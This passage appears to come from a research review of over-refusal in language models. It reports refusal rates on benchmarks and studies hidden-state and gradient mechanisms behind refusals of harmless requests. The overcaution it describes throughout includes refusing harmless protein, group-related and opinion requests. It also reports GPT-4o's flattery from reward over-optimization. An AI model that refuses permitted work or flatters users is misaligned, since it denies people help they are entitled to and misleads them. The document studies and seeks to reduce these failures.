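Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77% of tasks about human proteins, up from 33% for Opus 4.5. Both models refused every task at the highest risk level, so there was no gain there. The increase looks like an overcorrection, but its source is unclear. Nearly all refusals by Anthropic's models cited safety policy, which *RefusalBench* interprets as evidence of a filter with a few standard replies. The higher rate may therefore reflect Anthropic's whole service more than the model itself.

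Jordan could separate classifier blocks from the model's own refusals because Anthropic's system reports when a classifier has stopped a request. Of 7,664 requests sent to Opus 5, the classifier stopped 794 and the model itself refused 790. On the hard OR-Bench requests, the classifier accounted for almost three quarters of the refusals. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol had 146 blocks in the whole test, and the Gemini models had fewer.

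If such a filter catches the most blatant requests first, the model's own refusals will seem to decline at that extreme, creating a false peak. Opus 5 itself refused 81% of all requests in StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, but only 60% of those in HarmBench, mostly because the classifier stopped twice as large a share of the HarmBench requests. Of the requests that reached the model, it refused 97% in StrongREJECT and 91% in HarmBench.

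A filter is usually a deliberate policy. Its false positives, such as those from Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards, are weak evidence of what the main model learned from refusal training.

Llama 2's refusals also depended on its original system prompt. When Röttger and colleagues removed it, full refusals of harmless requests fell from 38% to 14%, while full refusals of unsafe ones fell only from 99.5% to 97.5%. Meta dropped the prompt after this and other criticism. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-8B refused more harmless requests when its system prompt emphasised safety, but it did not refuse every request even when given the instruction in their paper's title, *Please refuse to answer me!*

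### Images and statements about groups of people

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, including people of colour in German uniforms from the Second World War. Google said it had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. It also said the model had become more cautious than intended and had refused some innocuous requests.

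By Google's account, the main fault was that Gemini applied an intended behavior too widely, though this is often described as an overcorrection of bias. Google intended Gemini to show a varied group of people for a request such as "a doctor", but Gemini did the same for requests about a particular time and place. That resembles a response spreading to the wrong cases more than a shift beyond the intended amount. It is also unclear from Google's word "tuned" how much of the behavior came from training and how much from instructions added to users' requests.

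Language models show a similar problem with statements about groups. In the 2026 audit, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 12% of those that mentioned Latino people. The related Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who expressed pride in being Jewish, and its stated reason was that a reply might seem discriminatory. Training against hate speech could have made group names an incidental cue for refusal. According to the audit, gaps in the training data are a likely reason why models protect some groups more than others, but the audit was also done without access to that data.

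### Caution about giving opinions

Training against unwarranted confidence could make a model too reluctant to commit. Jordan asked nine models to give a single pick on matters of opinion, such as which institution of a certain kind was the worst at admitting mistakes. Claude Opus 5 gave one 29% of the time, Opus 4.8 4%, and GPT-5.6 sol 59%. Two AI raters judged that in almost all of the refusals they examined, the model cited a lack of knowledge, for example by saying that it would be guessing.

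This is hard to call an overcorrection. Jordan selected the questions because Opus 5 sometimes refused them, and declining to name the worst institution without evidence may be sensible. There is also no comparison with the same models before any training against overconfidence.

### From flattery to coldness

OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT in 2025 comes closest to the overcorrection that peak shift would predict. In April, an update made its GPT-4o model extremely flattering. Lambert gives the example of a user who claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet" and got a reply calling this "incredibly powerful". OpenAI changed the system prompt, then withdrew the update within days.

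OpenAI said the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened another signal that had kept flattery in check. The problem therefore came from training and looks like over-optimization of a flawed score. Lambert similarly warns that preference data can give too much weight to being supportive and too little to being accurate.

For GPT-5, released that August, OpenAI scored replies for flattery and used the scores as a reward signal to reduce it. Many users then complained that the new model was cold and said they missed GPT-4o. OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers and made GPT-5 warmer, with small touches such as "Good question". OpenAI said its tests showed no increase in flattery.

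The coldness users complained about in GPT-5 is in the direction peak shift predicts, but a reward that simply rises as flattery falls could also have produced it. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, and OpenAI has not published the replies it used in training, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-5 moved further from flattery than the highest-scoring replies did. The complaints may also partly reflect what users were used to, since a neutral reply seems colder after GPT-4o.

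The repair is another reason to doubt that peak shift explains GPT-5's coldness. If OpenAI could add warmth without bringing back flattery, the two traits are at least partly separate. The coldness may then have been a side effect on a different dimension rather than a point further along the line from flattery to frankness.

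## Measurements inside models: how refusal spreads to harmless requests

Benchmarks only count refusals. With an open model, researchers can also directly measure what happens inside the model before it refuses, mainly through hidden states and training gradients.

A language model passes text through a series of layers (32 in Llama-2-7B-Chat). Each layer represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called a hidden state. The hidden state at the last token matters most for refusal because the model starts its reply from there.

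A training gradient is a list with one number for each trainable weight. It gives the direction of weight change that would most increase the error on an example, so training moves the weights the opposite way. If two examples have similar gradients, learning from one also changes the model's reply to the other. The term is unrelated to the generalization gradient, though similar training gradients can broaden a generalization gradient.

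### Where harmful and harmless requests overlap

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, recorded Llama-2-7B-Chat's hidden states for 300 harmful, 300 borderline harmless and 300 ordinary requests. They reduced each hidden state to two numbers to plot it. At layer 13, the harmful and borderline requests were visibly separate, but in deeper layers they overlapped more and more. The larger Llama-2-13B-Chat showed the same pattern, with the separation at layer 14.

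The model may therefore distinguish the two kinds of request at first and then lose the distinction. But each plot shows only the two directions in which the hidden states vary most, so requests that overlap on the plot may still differ in other directions. The borderline requests also came from collections that this model often refuses, so in the later layers they may resemble harmful requests only because the model is about to refuse both.

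Some evidence supports this second explanation. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn. Hidden states at the end of the instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. A model can therefore represent a request as harmless and still refuse it.

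Zhao and colleagues also extracted a direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Adding either one to the hidden states of harmless requests could make the model refuse. To tell the two apart, they followed each request with a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" Adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". The change to "Certainly" is more informative, because "No" is also a typical refusal word and the refusal direction might make that answer more likely whatever the model's judgement. *HARC* (2026) builds on this work with a training method that couples the two directions to make models harder to trick into harmful replies.

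The same problem affects the hidden-state evidence from Xue and colleagues. They trained Llama 2 on refusals alone, gave it everyday requests, and compared the hidden states for these with those for the stripped-down training requests, which were harmful requests rewritten without the harmful intent. From layer 15 onwards, the everyday requests that the model refused were closer than those it answered to their nearest 5, 10, 15 or 20 stripped-down requests.

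Spread of refusal predicts this result. But the trained model also refused nearly all of the stripped-down requests, and the comparison used hidden states at the last token in the later layers. The hidden states for the everyday requests may have been similar to those for the stripped-down ones because the model was about to refuse both. Hidden states recorded before refusal training would be a better test, because refusals could not have affected them.

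### How harmful examples favour refusal

Another measure of resemblance is the kernel $K$, which is calculated from gradients and measures how much learning from one example carries over to another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* estimated the size of $K$ for 25 harmful, 25 borderline and 25 ordinary requests. It was high between harmful and borderline requests and stayed fairly stable throughout safety training, so ordinary fine-tuning did little to make the model treat them differently. The estimate measures only the strength of the effect, so it does not show whether learning from a harmful example makes refusal of a borderline request more or less likely.

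The same work tracked the total probability that Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, gave to a fixed list of refusal phrases. For ordinary requests, such as one about how hurricanes form, this probability reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training. The probability of refusal phrases can therefore rise before the model's refusal rate does.

Chen and colleagues worked out the direction of the effect. For a borderline request $x$, let $y'$ be a refusal and $y$ a helpful answer. The refusal-preference margin is

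$$m = \ln p(y' \mid x) - \ln p(y \mid x)$$

It is positive when the model gives the refusal a higher probability than the answer. A small training step of size $\eta$ on harmful examples changes it by approximately

$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,(g' - g)\cdot \bar g$$

where $g'$ is the gradient for refusing $x$, $g$ is the gradient for answering it, and $\bar g$ is the average gradient of the harmful examples.

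Suppose a made-up model has only two weights, with $\bar g = (1, 0.2)$, $g' = (0.8, 0.1)$, $g = (0.3, 0.4)$ and $\eta = 0.1$. The step raises the log-probability of refusing by 0.082 and that of answering by 0.038. Both replies become more likely, but the margin shifts by 0.044 towards refusal.

In practice, the gradients of the harmful examples lay mostly along a few shared directions. Chen and colleagues used the top ten and split the change in the margin into a contribution $A$ from these directions and a contribution $R$ from all the others. For a small enough step, the margin is certain to rise if

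$$A > |R|$$

If the first weight in the example stands for the shared directions, $A$ is 0.5 and $R$ is −0.06, so the condition holds.

Chen and colleagues checked the condition on 200 new borderline requests in three models, after each of five passes through the training data. It held for 70.3% to 83.7% of the requests. The margin can also rise when the condition fails, as long as $A + R$ is positive, so harmful examples may favour refusal more often than these figures indicate. But the predicted changes correlated only modestly with the changes after an actual step (0.24 to 0.37). Chen and colleagues also do not present this coupling as the only cause of over-refusal.

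Part of the coupling comes from the wording of refusals, which tends to be similar and so produces similar gradients even when the requests have little in common. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gradients' total squared size lay along the top ten directions. The share was 78% for harmful requests paired with refusals, 57% for ordinary requests paired with the same refusals, and 29% for those ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. This fits Kim and Kim's finding that refusals with a fixed opening increase over-refusal. The difference between 57% and 78% may reflect harmfulness, or just that the harmful requests were more alike.

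The margin calculation describes how refusal spreads, as responding does after the first rewarded trial in Blough's model. It covers only the updates from harmful examples, so it leaves out the correction from the S− that produces peak shift.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on data that included helpful answers to borderline requests. The average margin on new borderline requests fell from 0.215 to −0.093, so the helpful examples more than offset the model's tendency to refuse.

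### Changing the updates

Chen and colleagues then tried to reduce over-refusal by changing the training. Their data contained 200 harmful requests with refusals, and 200 ordinary and 100 borderline requests with helpful answers. Their method removes the part of each borderline example's update that lies along the ten shared directions. It also pushes apart the final-layer hidden states of harmful and borderline requests. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Its first three columns show the percentage of harmless requests answered.

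| | OR-Bench, hard | XSTest | OKTest | Harmful JailbreakBench requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 26 | 80 | 76 | 96 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66 | 90 | 92 | 96 |
| Updates changed | 72 | 92 | 94 | 95 |
| Hidden states separated | 69 | 91 | 94 | 96 |
| Both | 77 | 95 | 97 | 96 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, which included near negatives. The full method added another 11 percentage points on the hard OR-Bench requests. It also helped on OKTest, a set of borderline requests not used in training.

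The method doesn't change the updates from harmful examples, so its success is only indirect evidence that those updates cause over-refusal. The method assumes that an update towards answering a borderline request can also make the model more likely to refuse it. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the harmful updates more directly by halving the weight on harmful examples. The model then answered 69% of the hard OR-Bench requests instead of 66%, and 97% of the OKTest requests instead of 92%, but it handled only 86% of the JailbreakBench requests safely. A higher threshold for refusing would also produce this pattern.

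### Separating requests before safety training

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* trains a model to separate borderline requests from harmful ones before it learns to refuse. The first stage uses 250 borderline requests from XSTest and 500 harmful ones. It pushes the hidden states of the two groups apart at a middle layer, 13 or 15 depending on the model, and leaves the later layers unchanged. The second stage is ordinary safety training on 20,000 general instructions and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals.

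The first stage substantially reduced the gradient coupling between harmful and borderline requests. The table shows its effect on refusals after both stages. One comparison model had no first stage, and another had the XSTest requests added to its ordinary safety training instead.

| | Qwen2.5-7B: OR-Bench answered | Qwen2.5-7B: harmful handled safely | Llama 3 8B: OR-Bench answered | Llama 3 8B: harmful handled safely |
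|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training only | 34 | 95 | 59 | 93 |
| XSTest requests added to safety training | 53 | 95 | 59 | 91 |
| Separation first | 71 | 94 | 85 | 91 |

On XSTest itself, Qwen answered 93% of requests, up from 66%, but the first stage had used those same requests. The OR-Bench results are more convincing because those requests were new. One drawback was that an AI judge preferred the separated models' replies in about 46% of comparisons with models that had only safety training.

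This is good evidence that internal resemblance contributes to over-refusal, since changing it before the model learned to refuse changed the result. But it does not distinguish spread from peak shift, because in Blough's model reducing the overlap between the S+ and the S− reduces both.

### Repetitive refusals and the middle layers

*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also links over-refusal to repetitive refusals. In the replies of one safety dataset, only 4.8% of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 20.5% in general instruction data. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on mixtures with increasing shares of safety data. They reported that false refusals on XSTest rose from 63% with no safety data to 84% with 40% safety data and 97% with only safety data. The 63% is surprisingly high for a model trained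 without safety examples. They also describe the measure as a "precision", so these figures may not be simple refusal rates.

As the share of safety data grew, one of the main directions of variation in the hidden states turned away from its direction in the model trained without safety data. Liu and colleagues therefore added a term to the training objective that acts on the variance of hidden states in the middle layers. With this term, the small Llama model answered 86% of harmless XSTest requests instead of 51% and also did better on several safety tests.

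The reason for this improvement is unclear. The paper's summary describes the new term as a penalty on variance concentrated in a few directions, but the printed formula rewards such concentration. If Liu and colleagues used that formula, needless refusals fell as concentration rose, which contradicts the summary's explanation. The experiment also did not arrange requests along a scale, so it could not show where refusal was strongest.

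### Looking beyond the harmful training requests

Nearly all of these measurements cover harmless requests, but a shifted peak in an internal refusal score would appear at requests more harmful than those in training.

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), OLMo-3-7B, an open model, refused 0%, 17%, 0% and 17% of harmful requests across four increasing levels of severity. There were too few refusals to show whether there is a peak.

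Reblitz-Richardson's work is more useful for choosing a scale on which to look for a peak shift. It swapped parts of the internal activity between 42 pairs of matched requests in OLMo-3 and measured how much of a full swap's effect each partial swap reproduced. Swapping only a direction for harm reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. Swapping 16 directions related to morality reproduced 24% of the effect on refusal, but 66% of the effect on the model's moral judgements. In Llama-3.1-8B, a similar swap of moral content reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement.

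Refusal may therefore depend on a fairly narrow signal of harm in OLMo and on broader moral content in Llama. If so, a scale of how wrong people consider a request could suit one model better than the other. Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varies more between types of risk than the refusal direction does. A scale that mixes fraud with weapons may not follow one path through the model's hidden states, so a test for peak shift should probably use only one type of harm.

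The layer at which refusal is measured also matters. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding harmful content to the activity at layer 16 raised the refusal score by 0.142, but removing it lowered the score by only 0.014, statistically indistinguishable from no change. Removing it in earlier layers had a consistent effect, so the layers before 16 seem to determine whether Llama refuses. A score taken after those layers could be nearly the same for all refused requests, which would hide a peak much as a refusal rate of 100% does.

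In a model that reasons before replying, the score at the end of the request may not determine whether the model refuses. When Reblitz-Richardson started the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with text that described a harmless request as suspicious, the model refused in all seven cases tested.

Before measuring refusals, researchers could use gradients to check whether a peak is likely, by calculating how strongly the harmful training requests are coupled to requests of increasing severity. If the coupling is strongest near the training requests and then falls, refusal could peak, as responses to colour do. If the coupling keeps growing, refusal is more likely to keep rising, as responses to loudness do.
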